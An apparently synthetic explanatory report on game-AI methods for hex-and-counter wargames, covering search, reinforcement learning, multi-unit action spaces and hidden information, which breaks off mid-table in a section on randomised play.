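# Why wargames are hard for game AI, and the case for human-crafted knowledge

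## What a wargame is and how programs choose moves

A wargame is a game that models armed conflict with explicit rules for movement, detection and combat. Two sides, usually called Blue and Red, give orders to units on a map, and the rules determine the results. The modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for a tactical *Kriegsspiel*. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army (British Ministry of Defence, *Wargaming Handbook*, 2017). Armed forces still use wargames for training and planning, and hobbyists have bought boxed ones since the 1950s.

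Computer programs have beaten world champions at chess, Go and the video game Dota 2. Their methods are less suited to wargames, which typically combine many units, hidden enemies, dice, and two sides with different forces and goals. Each of these features conflicts with something those programs relied on. People who build wargame opponents have usually responded by putting their own knowledge of good play into the program, as formulas for scoring positions, rules for individual units, and sometimes whole plans from experts. Game AI researchers have shown that, at least in Go, a program can do better without such knowledge.

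### The hex-and-counter game

The classic board wargame uses a map with a grid of hexagons ("hexes"). A hexagon's six neighbours are all the same distance away, whereas a square's diagonal neighbours are further away than its other neighbours. Each hex has terrain, such as woods, open ground or a town. The units are cardboard counters, or icons on a screen, with numbers for attack strength, defence strength and movement. *The Russian Campaign* has 225 counters and *Terrible Swift Sword* has 2,000. One set of rules usually supports many scenarios. Each scenario is one set-up of the game, with its own map, forces, starting positions, length and victory conditions.

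In a common turn order, a player first moves any or all of their units, each up to its movement allowance. Woods and hills use up more of the allowance than open ground. Units next to the enemy may then attack, after which the other player does the same. Unlike a chess player, who moves one piece per turn, a wargamer may move every piece. The complete set of orders for a turn is called a *joint action*.

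Many board wargames leave everything in view because hiding cardboard pieces is awkward. *Cityfight* (1979) hides units by having the players sit back to back with identical maps, and a player searches a hex by calling out its number. Computers can hide units easily, usually under a rule called *fog of war*, which lets players see their own units and only those enemy units that their own units can detect.

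Combat usually depends on odds and a die roll. The attacker divides the total strength of the attacking units by the defender's strength and finds the column for that ratio on a combat results table. The die roll picks the row. For example, units with a total strength of 6 attack a unit of strength 2 at odds of 3 to 1. On one simple table, the attacker loses two points on a roll of 1 and one point on a 2 or 3. The defender loses one point on a 4, two on a 5 and three on a 6. If the defender is in terrain that doubles its strength, the odds drop to 3 to 2, and the defender takes losses only on a 6. Much of the skill in these games is therefore in arranging good odds before the roll.

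A scenario typically ends after a set number of turns. In some scenarios, the side that holds a particular place at the end wins. Others award victory points for taking ground and destroying enemy units, and deduct points for losses.

### Hobby games, professional games and seminar games

Professional wargamers use the word more loosely. The Ministry of Defence counts both a few friends with a historical hobby game and a multinational exercise as wargames, and notes that no single definition is generally accepted. Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, favour one by the wargame designer Peter Perla, which requires that no actual forces take part and that events and the players' decisions affect each other. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires human players to make the decisions. If an automated system makes them, the activity is simulation-assisted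 analysis, so a program playing against itself is not wargaming. This is reasonable for people who run wargames to learn from human decisions, but it doesn't affect how well a program can play. For that question, a wargame is its map, units and rules, whether a person or a program gives the orders.

*Adjudication*, the way a game settles the outcome of orders, does matter. Allied Command Transformation lists four ways: experts decide the result, the players agree on it, a model or simulation helps to calculate it, or fixed rules determine it. Seminar and matrix games, in which players argue for what their moves would achieve, typically use expert judgement or agreement. This report leaves those games out because they have no written rules that a program could use to simulate what a move leads to, and often no clear winner.

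Professional games with computer adjudication are much closer to hobby wargames, and the two best-known examples are commercial products. *Command: Modern Air/Naval Operations* covers war at sea and in the air. The United States and many of its NATO partners use it, and Black and Darken report that China built its *Mozi* system to imitate it. *Flashpoint Campaigns* covers land combat on hexes. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) commissioned, is the main study of how game AI applies to games like these.

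Players can give orders far more often in *Command* than in *Flashpoint Campaigns*. *Command* runs in real time, so a player can give an order at any second of a two- or three-hour game, which allows up to about ten thousand decisions. (Goodman and colleagues give a figure of a hundred thousand, but their own assumption of one action per second does not support it.) In *Flashpoint Campaigns*, the player enters orders for all units at a few fixed points and then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time, while built-in routines decide when each unit moves, shoots or retreats. A program that plays wargames can therefore face a few enormous decisions or thousands of small ones, depending on how much the designer leaves to the units' built-in routines.

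### How programs choose a move

All the main methods need a *forward model*, which takes a state of the game and a set of orders and returns the next state. A program uses it to look ahead and see what an action leads to. Every computer game contains something that does this, but for planning it must also be fast, and the program must be able to copy it mid-game to try orders without changing the real game. A chess position is trivial to copy, but Goodman and colleagues report that earlier attempts to attach modern AI to existing wargames ran into trouble because the games ran slowly, had no clean interface for a program and could not easily branch.

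*Tree search* chooses a move by examining the possible sequences of moves and replies that could follow. If each turn offers *b* legal moves, looking *d* moves ahead leads to *b*^*d* positions. With 30 moves available, that is 810,000 positions at four moves ahead and about 656 billion at eight. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, a formula or network that scores a position without playing it out. A crude one for chess adds up the value of the pieces. In *minimax*, the program works backwards from these scores, taking the highest at its own turns and assuming the lowest at the opponent's, then plays the move with the best resulting score. It can also skip branches that could not change the answer, which saves a lot of work. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with search of this general kind.

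*Monte Carlo tree search* samples continuations and grows the tree where the samples look promising. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, break each round into four steps. Selection goes down the existing tree to its edge. Expansion adds a new position there. Evaluation estimates what the position is worth, in the original method by playing the game out to the end with quick moves. Backup uses the result to update every position along the path. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and then, as a rule, plays the move it has tried most. The delicate part is selection, which has to weigh moves that have done well against moves it has barely tried. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, selected the move *a* with the highest value of

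Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average result so far, P(a) is the probability that a trained network assigns to it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. If c = 1, N = 100 and P(a) = 0.1, a move the search has never tried gets a bonus of 1, and a move it has tried 99 times gets a bonus of 0.01.

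*Reinforcement learning* does most of its computation before the match. In the standard account, which Black and Darken set out, an agent observes a state, picks an action according to its *policy* (a probability for each action in each state), receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Over many games, training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward in the long run. Early versions kept a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, which is impractical for a game as large as chess, so current ones train a neural network to generalise from states it has seen to states it has not. In *self-play*, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the program, so they improve along with it. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 champions, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. OpenAI trained it on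 games that ran from start to finish and could not be copied partway through, which shows that reinforcement learning needs less from the forward model than search does.

The strongest board-game programs combine these methods. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict human moves from 160,000 games by strong amateurs. It then improved the network by self-play until it beat the imitating version in 80% of games, and used 30 million positions from further self-play to train a second network to predict the winner. AlphaGo chose each move by tree search guided by these networks. AlphaGo Zero didn't use human games. According to Yin and colleagues, it plays itself using tree search guided by its current network, trains the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner, and repeats. As the network improves, so does the search, which produces better games for the next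 round of training. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero is a difficult precedent for anyone who wants to put human knowledge into a wargame program, because it became a stronger player than AlphaGo without learning from expert moves.

Chess and Go suit these methods unusually well. Both players see the whole board, and there are no dice. On each turn, a player makes one move from a short list, at most 361 points in Go. Both sides have the same goal and nearly the same means, so one network can play either side. The outcome of a game is clear, and the rules take almost no computing time to run. Every game also starts from the same position, so a program needs to learn only that set-up.

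### The 2020 comparison with other games

Goodman and colleagues asked which of these conveniences wargames lack, and which other games also lack them. Their list of fourteen features has become a natural framework for the subject. Besides Go, they looked at StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which each player builds and commands an army; Dota 2, in which two teams of five players each control one hero; and MicroRTS, a simple strategy game made for research. The table lists the features that most clearly separate the games.

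| | *Command* and *Flashpoint* | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | MicroRTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders go to | many units | one stone | many units | one hero per player | many units |
| Enemy units | under fog of war | in full view | under fog of war | under fog of war | in full view |
| Chance events | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Result | victory points | win or loss | win or loss | win or loss | win or loss |
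| Starting set-up | varies | fixed | varies | varies | varies |
| The two sides | asymmetric | symmetric | asymmetric | asymmetric | symmetric |
| Small changes in position | usually matter little | can decide the game | usually matter little | usually matter little | usually matter little |

The last row describes a feature that makes wargames easier for AI. Shifting a Go stone by one point can lose the game, but moving an infantry company a few metres normally changes little, so a network can treat similar positions alike. There are exceptions, such as when those few metres take the company out of a wood and into the enemy's view. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the number of possible states, which is often quoted for Go, is a poor measure of how hard a wargame is.

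By this comparison, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are the most similar to wargames, and Go is much less similar. The table's one-word entries make the games look more alike than they are, though. StarCraft II counts as asymmetric because its factions have different units, but both players start from similar positions and have to destroy each other. In a wargame, one side may have twice the force, and the other may only need to hold out. The table omits two features of wargames because none of the other games has them. A wargame's objective can change partway through, for instance when a commander is ordered to fall back. And in many professional games with human umpires, the commander learns only what units report, which may be much less than they can see.

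Goodman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that many wargames are not fundamentally harder for a program than expert-level StarCraft. But AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, had reached the game's top rank only after learning from human demonstrations, with each agent training on up to 200 years of play, at a total cost that one estimate put at several million dollars. Goodman and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend that on a single wargame. They recommended starting with small scenarios, such as two or three destroyers hunting a submarine, rather than something like an amphibious assault on an archipelago.

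The report's list of wargame features is less dated than its conclusions about what AI could do and what resources that would take. The features follow from the rules of the games, which have not changed, but the conclusions describe the state of the art in 2020. The report does not consider language models as players. In 2025, *WGSR-Bench* tested an agent built on a language model in 13 wargame scenarios, where its average win rate ranged from 5% to 65%.

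### A small wargame

A small game can show most of these features. The map is a 10 by 10 grid of hexes with one town. Blue has six units and Red has four. Each unit can move up to two hexes per turn, so it has at most 19 destinations: its own hex, the six hexes around it and the twelve around those. A unit near the edge of the map has fewer. Dice and a results table decide combat.

Blue cannot see a Red unit until a Blue unit is next to it. Blue wins if it holds the town after turn 10. Otherwise Red wins, even if the town is empty. Red can therefore win by defending the town, retaking it at the last moment or slowing Blue down on the way.

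## Large action spaces and orders to many units

A Go player places one stone per turn. In the small wargame, Blue moves six units per turn, each to any of up to 19 destinations regardless of where the others go, so Blue has up to 19^6 = 47,045,881 joint actions. Red has four units and up to 19^4 = 130,321 replies. One full turn therefore allows up to about 6 × 10^12 pairs of Blue and Red orders, not counting the different results of dice rolls.

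These are upper bounds, since units block each other and some stand near the edge of the map. They also leave out the sequence in which units move, which can matter, for example when one unit has to leave a hex before another can enter it. Blue can move six units in 6! = 720 different sequences, which raises the bound to about 34 billion. Neither figure includes the choice of attacks.

### What the numbers measure

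The *action space* is the set of all joint actions open to a player at a decision. The *branching factor* is the number of different positions that can come next. It is usually close to the number of joint actions. It can be smaller, because swapping the destinations of two identical Blue units changes the joint action but not the resulting position. Dice can make it larger, because one set of orders can then lead to several positions. The *state space* is the set of all positions the game can reach. Go has about 10^170 positions, while the small wargame has only about 10^20 ways to place ten units on 100 hexes. Yet Blue has 130,000 times as many options per turn as a Go player.

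The *number of decisions* is how many times a player has to choose during a game. Most of the figures below come from Goodman and colleagues. The number of decisions in Dota 2 comes from Yin and colleagues, who assume one decision every four frames.

| Game | Largest action space | Decisions per player |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 361 | usually over 100 |
| Dota 2 | about 10^5 | about 20,000 |
| StarCraft II | 10^8 as mouse clicks, above 10^10 as orders to units | above 10^5 |
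| *Command* | above 10^10 | up to about 10^4 |
| *Flashpoint Campaigns* | above 10^10 | a few |
| Small wargame (Blue) | about 4.7 × 10^7 | 10 |

StarCraft II has two entries because the size of an action space depends partly on how the designer defines an action. A program that clicks on the screen has fewer options at each step than one that orders all its units at once, but it needs more steps.

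A raw count overstates the difficulty, because many joint actions amount to the same plan. If only two of Blue's units are near the enemy and it hardly matters where the other four end up, Blue's important choice is among 19^2 = 361 pairs of destinations, which is also the number of points on a Go board. The largest action space in a game can also be far from typical. Ontañón (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*, measured the options open to players in MicroRTS. On one 12 by 12 map, the largest count was 8 × 10^19 and the median was 15,330. However, most MicroRTS units are busy finishing earlier orders at any given moment, whereas every surviving unit in a turn-based wargame is free every turn.

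Sometimes one hex does matter, as at the edge of a wood, and sometimes a single combination of orders decides the game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game of armies and fleets where all players reveal their written orders simultaneously. France has a strong position, but exactly two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a French unit. Random sampling finds one of them about once in a million tries, so a program that samples 1,000 sets has a 0.1% chance of finding the threat. The difficulty of an action space therefore depends less on its size than on how rare the good combinations of orders are and whether they resemble other fairly good ones that a program could find first.

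### Why plain tree search fails

Minimax has to score every pair of orders. At a million positions per second, it takes 71 days to score 6 × 10^12 pairs and look one turn ahead in a ten-turn game. This calculation assumes the game has no dice or hidden units. The program can save time by skipping branches that cannot change the answer. In the best case, where it always examines the strongest orders first, looking one turn ahead takes about 47 seconds, but looking two turns ahead still takes 70 years.

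Monte Carlo tree search doesn't try to cover everything, but it still relies on trying the promising actions many times. Suppose it has time for 10,000 rounds:

1. Blue's current position has 47 million possible continuations. UCB1, a standard selection rule, tries each of them once before it tries any of them again.
2. After 10,000 rounds, the program has tried 0.02% of the joint actions, once each.
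3. Each of these has the result of a single simulated game, which says very little about whether the orders were any good.
4. Since the program never goes back to a joint action, the tree never grows beyond Blue's first turn, and the program never looks for Red's best reply.
5. At the end it should play the joint action it has tried most, but 10,000 of them are tied.

Ontañón tested UCB1 with 10,000 samples on three MicroRTS positions, each with more than 10,000 joint actions, and found that it was choosing more or less at random. In a position with about a million joint actions, UCB1's choice scored about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the best method's choice scored about 0.14.

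AlphaGo's selection rule can repeat an action before trying all the others, but without a well-trained network it explores too little. If the network gives all 47 million joint actions the same probability, then after 10,000 rounds an untried one gets a bonus of 100 / 47,045,881, or about 0.000002 (with c = 1), so the search will keep repeating the first joint action that turned out reasonably well. A network that gave each joint action its own probability would also be awkward to build, because with 256 numbers feeding its last layer, that layer alone would need 12 billion weights.

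Letting the program choose among a few hand-written scripts cuts the action space drastically but also puts human knowledge into the program. The methods below all use the fact that a joint action consists of separate orders, and they contain no knowledge of warfare.

### Ordering units one after another

A program can treat each unit's order as a separate move in the tree. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023), which deals with robots or vehicles that must not get in each other's way, gives every unit its own level in the tree, stores the orders, and carries them out when the last unit has one. Blue's turn becomes six choices among 19 options instead of one choice among 47 million. The complete tree still has 47 million endpoints, but after 19 samples the search has tried every order for the first unit and can focus the next samples on the better ones.

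Programs for Arimaa and Hearthstone, a board game and a card game in which players take several actions per turn, already work like this. In *Split Moves for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Kowalski, Mika and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a range of board games without dice or hidden information and concluded that it can make a program much stronger. They also describe two problems. Some partial moves cannot be completed. For example, a chess program that first picks a piece and then a square may pick a piece that has no legal move. Their program then backs up and tries another. The tree also grows more slowly, because a search that adds one position per round now adds only part of a turn. Adding the whole turn at once fixes this but slows the search somewhat.

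Splitting the turn is convenient, and in some games it is necessary for good play. *SkyNet* (2026) makes this argument about Skyjo, a card game in which a player draws a card and then decides whether to keep it. A program that chose the whole turn in advance would have to make that decision before seeing the card. Likewise, in the small wargame, if Blue's first unit finds a hidden Red unit by moving next to it, Blue can take that into account when it orders the other five. Splitting the turn doesn't have this benefit in *Flashpoint Campaigns*, because players enter all their orders before any unit moves.

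The main drawback of splitting a turn into one order per unit is that coordinated attacks become harder to find. Suppose Blue can take the town only if three units attack together, and each has just one hex from which it can join in. The search moves the first unit up and at first picks the other two units' destinations at random. Both reach the right hexes in only one sample out of 361. In the rest, the first unit is left exposed, so its average result is poor, and the search turns to other orders before it has found the attack. It would find the attack with enough samples, but splitting also makes the tree deeper. One full turn by both sides now takes ten levels instead of two, which leaves fewer samples for each level.

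### Networks that output orders unit by unit

A neural network can similarly avoid listing all 47 million combinations of orders by giving a probability to each order for each unit. For Blue, that is 6 × 19 = 114 outputs.

*Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) describes two ways to give orders to many units in MicroRTS. GridNet outputs an order for every cell of the map, even empty ones. This is easy to build because the output always has the same shape, but most of the output is unused. On a map of 100 hexes with 19 orders each, the network computes 1,900 numbers and Blue uses 114. Unit action simulation instead handles the units one at a time. It picks an order for the first unit, simulates the result, and feeds the new position to the network before picking the next order. This avoids the unused output and lets later units respond to earlier ones, but it needs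 a forward model that can run partway through a turn.

*Gym-μRTS* (2021) compares agents trained with GridNet and with unit action simulation. The GridNet agents learned to gather resources with three workers, which no existing MicroRTS program had done. *Gym-μRTS* suggests that this is because GridNet training credits a good result to the whole set of orders, while unit action simulation credits it to individual units. One of the agents outperformed the existing programs on a 16 by 16 map, though it always started from the same corner.

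GridNet's weakness is that it picks all the orders at once, without letting one unit's order depend on another's. The simplest programs explicitly assume that units' orders are independent. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) presents a program for the strategy game *Civilization*, where 18 units with 15 actions each have about 10^21 joint actions. The program treats each unit's choice as independent of the rest.

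*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can fail in a very small game. Two units each choose between two actions, and they get a reward of 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. In wargame terms, two units have to guard two fords, one each. A common training method, value decomposition, learns separate scores for each unit's orders and assumes that the best joint action combines each unit's own best order. It cannot represent this game. If the first unit's score is higher for the north ford, sending it south looks worse, although that is just as good when the other unit goes north. If each unit's scores for the two fords are equal, all four combinations get the same score, including the two that leave a ford open.

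Using one policy for both units doesn't work either. If each goes north with probability p, they cover both fords with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Fu and colleagues prove that two separately trained policies can learn to divide the fords between them, but which division they settle on depends on how training started. If the second unit's choice can depend on the first's, a single network can learn both divisions. Coordination is often easier in a real wargame, because two units are rarely in exactly the same situation and a network can use the difference to tell them apart. But the example shows why it helps to give orders in sequence even when the rules don't require it.

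Goodman and colleagues mention planning for small groups of nearby units as a compromise. If Blue's six units form three pairs, the program compares 3 × 361 = 1,083 options. It can coordinate the two units in each pair, but it misses any plan that requires coordination between pairs.

### Combinatorial bandits and naive sampling

In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a player has to find the best of several options by trying them, and each try gives an uncertain reward. In a *combinatorial* bandit problem, each option is a combination of smaller choices, like a joint action. Santiago Ontañón introduced *naive sampling* for such problems in 2013. It assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly the sum of what each unit's order contributes:

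value(a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ)

The program keeps an average result for every order of every unit, which makes 114 averages for Blue. It also keeps an average for each complete joint action it has tried. In each round, it either explores or exploits. To explore, it builds a joint action by choosing each unit's order separately, usually the one with the best average and sometimes a random one. To exploit, it repeats the joint action with the best average so far. It then simulates the result and updates both sets of averages. When time runs out, it plays the joint action it has tried most often.

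Naive sampling does better because it shares information between joint actions. After 10,000 samples, plain search has one result for each of 10,000 joint actions, while naive sampling has, on average, more than 500 results for each of a unit's 19 orders.

The assumption is false whenever units depend on each other, but Ontañón points out that it only has to hold loosely. Good joint actions should tend to consist of orders that do well on average. The program also records the results of complete joint actions, so it will eventually find the best one even if the assumption is wrong, though this can take a very long time. In his tests of sampling, each unit chose at random 40% of the time when exploring. If the best plan needs six orders that all look bad individually, the chance of building it in one exploring round is (0.4/19)^6, or about one in 11 billion. Blind guessing would find it once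 in 47 million tries, which makes naive sampling 244 times worse at finding this sort of plan, though such an extreme case must be rare.

In the MicroRTS tests, naive sampling had the best average result of seven methods in all three positions. Its lead was statistically significant in the positions with about a million and 9.28 × 10^22 joint actions, but not in the one with 10,368. In the biggest position the lead was small, with a score of 0.179 against 0.174 for the next best method. Naive sampling also needs a reasonable number of samples. In full games with 500 simulations per game cycle, a simpler method did slightly better, apparently because the averages for single orders were still too unreliable. Choosing entirely at random for the first quarter of the samples largely fixed this. The number of samples needed matters in practice for wargames because their forward models tend to be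 slow. Even in MicroRTS, 1,000 simulations took 0.6 seconds on a 12 by 12 map.

*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) combines the same additive idea with a learned model and tree search. For *n* units with *d* orders each, the program estimates *nd* values instead of *d*^*n*. To limit the harm when a joint action's value isn't the sum of its units' values, training penalises the program more for underrating good joint actions than for overrating them. The program beat other learning and search methods in small StarCraft battles. But its estimate is still a sum, so it can't describe the two fords correctly.

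### Searching a shortlist

A program can also search only some of the joint actions. The standard form of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has to list every action. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) changed it to sample actions from its network and search only those, with a correction for how likely each was to be drawn. They tested it on Go and on simulated robot control. The search cannot choose an action outside the sample, so it may miss a good one.

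Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with that risk in Diplomacy, where a player can have 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each. Their program, DORA, starts with a shortlist of joint actions from its network. It then takes a good one, picks a spot on the map, and changes the orders of the units around that spot. If the best of these variations improves on the current plan, DORA adds it to the list, and the network learns to suggest it. The method assumes that the units whose orders need to fit together are near each other, which should hold in most wargames too.

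These local variations worked much better than random additions. On the Elo scale used in chess, Bakhtin and colleagues rated the program at 927 with no additions to the list during training, 956 with random ones and 1,023 with local variations. DORA learned entirely by self-play, without human games or extra rewards for intermediate goals. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it won 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

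DORA's play in Diplomacy is the best evidence that a huge action space does not by itself force programmers to put in human knowledge. But Diplomacy lacks other difficulties of wargames. The whole board is in view, there are no dice, and every game of the two-player version starts from the same position. A program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games, and 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra joint actions during play. DORA's network had therefore still overlooked some useful orders.

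### AlphaZero on a hex-and-counter map

In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) applied AlphaZero to a game much closer to a hobby wargame. Its rules are a simplified version of the Standard Combat Series, a family of commercial board wargames. Units and terrain work much as in other hex-and-counter games, and units can share a hex up to a limit. Reinforcements arrive during the game, and whoever controls more of the victory hexes at the end wins. The game has no hidden information, and combat uses no dice. The side with the lower total strength loses its strongest unit, and in a tie each side loses one.

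The program's input is a stack of grids the size of the map. Separate grids show the strengths of each side's units, whether they have moved or attacked, the terrain, the victory hexes, the coming reinforcements, and the current turn and phase. If up to S units can share a hex and the input includes the next R reinforcements for each side, there are 19S + 12(R + 1) grids. AlphaGo's input always showed the board from the point of view of the player to move, but Palma and colleagues gave each side its own fixed grids because the two sides in a wargame often have different goals.

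The program moves one unit by one hex at a time. To attack, it picks a target, adds attacking units one by one, and then confirms. Its output has (9S + 3) × height × width entries: 6S grids for moves in six directions, S + 2 for attacks, one for placing reinforcements, and 2S for leaving a unit where it is or keeping it out of combat. With one unit per hex (S = 1), the 10 by 10 map of the small wargame would need 1,200 outputs. This method extends the unit-by-unit method by splitting each move into single-hex steps, which makes the sequence of decisions longer. Moving six units two hexes each takes twelve decisions, not counting attacks.

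The network is *recurrent*: it feeds its intermediate output through the same block of layers several times. It also accepts maps of any size. Palma and colleagues hoped to train it on small maps, which takes less computation, and then have it play on larger ones by repeating the block more times. This approach had worked for mazes.

They trained it on 5 by 5 maps in four scenarios. In the asymmetric one, two infantry units attack one that is behind a line of mountains. In the symmetric one, each side has two infantry units, and a variant gives each side two more during the game. In the random one, each side has two infantry units and one armoured unit on randomly generated terrain. They tested it against two opponents. One moved at random. The other, Goal Rush, placed its units at random, sent each towards the nearest victory hex and attacked whatever was in the way. The table gives the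 percentages of wins, draws and losses against Goal Rush over 250 games each.

| Scenario | Program plays | With tree search | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | stronger side | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Asymmetric | weaker side | 0 / 70.4 / 29.6 | 0 / 51.6 / 48.4 |
| Symmetric | first | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0 | 73.0 / 27.0 / 0 |
| Symmetric | second | 80.5 / 19.5 / 0 | 75.6 / 24.4 / 0 |
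| Symmetric, reinforced | first | 94.4 / 5.6 / 0 | 79.2 / 19.2 / 1.6 |
| Symmetric, reinforced | second | 98.0 / 2.0 / 0 | 89.2 / 9.2 / 1.6 |
| Random terrain | first | 92.8 / 5.2 / 2.0 | 60.4 / 28.4 / 11.2 |
| Random terrain | second | 80.4 / 17.6 / 2.0 | 59.2 / 30.4 / 10.4 |

Training clearly improved the program's play. As the weaker side in the asymmetric scenario, it drew 70% of its games, whereas random play loses 96%. It also coped with terrain it had not been trained on, where tree search added 20 to 30 percentage points to its win rate. For the reinforced scenario, it started from the network trained on the simpler version and needed only a little more training.

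But these tests are very small. The scenarios have three to eight units in total on 25 hexes, while published wargames can have hundreds of units. Goal Rush doesn't plan or defend, and the program never played a person or another serious program. The results show that the encoding works and that AlphaZero can learn from it, but they are limited evidence of how strong the program is.

Palma and colleagues' attempt to move to larger maps failed. They used an even simpler game, with one unit and one victory hex on open ground, and tried maps from 5 by 5 up to 12 by 12. The win rate fell steeply as the map grew, repeating the recurrent block more often made no difference, and an ordinary network without the recurrent design did better. They suggest that a small battle may be a poorer guide to a large one than a small maze is to a large maze. More training might also have helped, since they trained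 these networks for only 1,100 steps, on ordinary processors, compared with 700,000 steps for AlphaZero. But the size of the action space cannot have caused the failure, because a game with one unit has hardly any joint actions.

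## Imperfect information and hidden enemies

Players see the whole map in Diplomacy, MicroRTS and the game that Palma and colleagues built. In the small wargame, Blue starts without seeing any Red units. A program playing Blue can't look ahead from the current position as a chess program does, because part of that position is hidden.

### Information sets and beliefs

A game has *imperfect information* if a player cannot see the whole state of the game. An *information set* contains all the states that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. Suppose Red's four units are all different, and Blue knows only that they are somewhere in 40 unseen hexes, at most one to a hex. Blue's information set then contains

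40 × 39 × 38 × 37 = 2,193,360

arrangements.

The number of possible Red arrangements changes as the game goes on. If a Blue unit advances and finds six of the 40 hexes empty, 34 × 33 × 32 × 31 = 1,113,024 arrangements remain, about half of the total. Each Red unit then moves up to two hexes unseen, and the number goes up again. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes the same effect in Fog of War chess, where a player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player's information set can go from hundreds of positions to millions and back within a few moves.

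The table shows how much information some games hide. The figures for poker and Stratego come from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).

| Game | What a player cannot see | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em, two players | the opponent's two cards | 1,326 at most |
| Small wargame (Blue) | where four Red units are | about 2.2 × 10^6 |
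| Fog of War chess | where most enemy pieces are | often 10^6, sometimes 10^9 |
| Stratego | which enemy piece is which | over 10^33 at the start |

A *belief* assigns a probability to each state in the information set. Treating all 2,193,360 arrangements as equally likely is a belief, but probably a bad one, because Red chose where to put its units. If most Red players keep a unit in the town, Blue should give little weight to arrangements that leave the town empty. Blue can also learn from Red not attacking. Suppose Blue thinks Red's strongest unit is equally likely to be near or far away, and that a nearby one would have attacked by now with probability 80%. If no attack comes, the probability that the unit is near falls from 1/2 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6. This result depends on the 80%, which is an assumption about how Red plays.

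Hidden units create a different kind of uncertainty from dice. Nobody can know a die roll in advance, but a hidden unit already has a location that scouting might reveal. Red knows that location and may have chosen it with Blue's likely plan in mind. Some games have only one kind of uncertainty, such as backgammon with its dice or Stratego with its hidden pieces, but wargames usually have both, sometimes in a single rule. Goodman and colleagues note that in *Command* and *Flashpoint Campaigns*, whether a unit spots an enemy depends partly on chance.

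### Searching guessed positions

*Determinization* is an easy way to reuse a chess or Go program in a game with hidden units. The program guesses a complete state from the information set, searches it as if both players could see everything, and repeats this for many guesses. It then plays the action with the best average score. Ian Frank and David Basin, who worked on programs for the card game bridge in the 1990s, described a systematic error in this method and named it *strategy fusion*.

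Suppose Red guards one of two mountain passes, and Blue thinks each is equally likely to be the guarded one. Attacking the open pass scores 1, and attacking the guarded one scores −1. Blue can also scout first and then attack the open pass, which scores 0.8 because scouting carries a penalty of 0.2. Or Blue can wait a turn and then attack, which carries no penalty but doesn't reveal where Red is.

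| Blue's plan | Score if Red guards north | Score if Red guards south | Average in the search | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack north | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack south | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scout, then attack | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait, then attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error is in the last row. When the program searches each state separately, it finds that Blue can wait and then attack south if the guard is in the north, or north if the guard is in the south. Both plans score 1, so waiting looks best. But the search has fused two strategies into one that Blue can't carry out, because after waiting Blue still doesn't know which pass is open.

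The program therefore waits every turn it can, until it has to attack blindly. More guesses don't help, because every guess contains the same error. More generally, a program that searches this way never gives up anything to gain information, since nothing is hidden in the states it searches. It never gives up anything to hide its own units either, because its search treats them as already visible to the enemy. These are serious weaknesses, since scouting and concealment are a large part of most wargames.

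To avoid strategy fusion, the search has to choose one action for the whole information set, which is all the states that the player cannot tell apart. Information-set Monte Carlo tree search samples a new complete state in each round but keeps one average per action across the whole set. After a wait, "attack north" has a single average of about 0, so the program scouts instead.

This change does not fix another error that Frank and Basin described, called *non-locality*. The probability of a state can depend on choices the enemy made earlier, in parts of the game outside the current search. If Red would have launched a raid whenever its guard was in the north, then the absence of a raid means that the guard is in the south. A program that still guesses north half the time spends those guesses on states that cannot occur.

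Goodman and colleagues note that determinization can work well in some games despite these flaws. The flaws should matter least in games where the hidden information soon becomes known whatever the players do.

### Why good play has to be random

So far, Red's guard has been in the north or south with fixed probabilities. A real opponent chooses where to put the guard based on what it expects Blue to do. Suppose now that the north pass is the better route, worth 2 to Blue if unguarded, while the south pass is worth 1 if unguarded. A guarded pass is worth 0.

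| | Red guards north | Red guards south |
|---|---|---|
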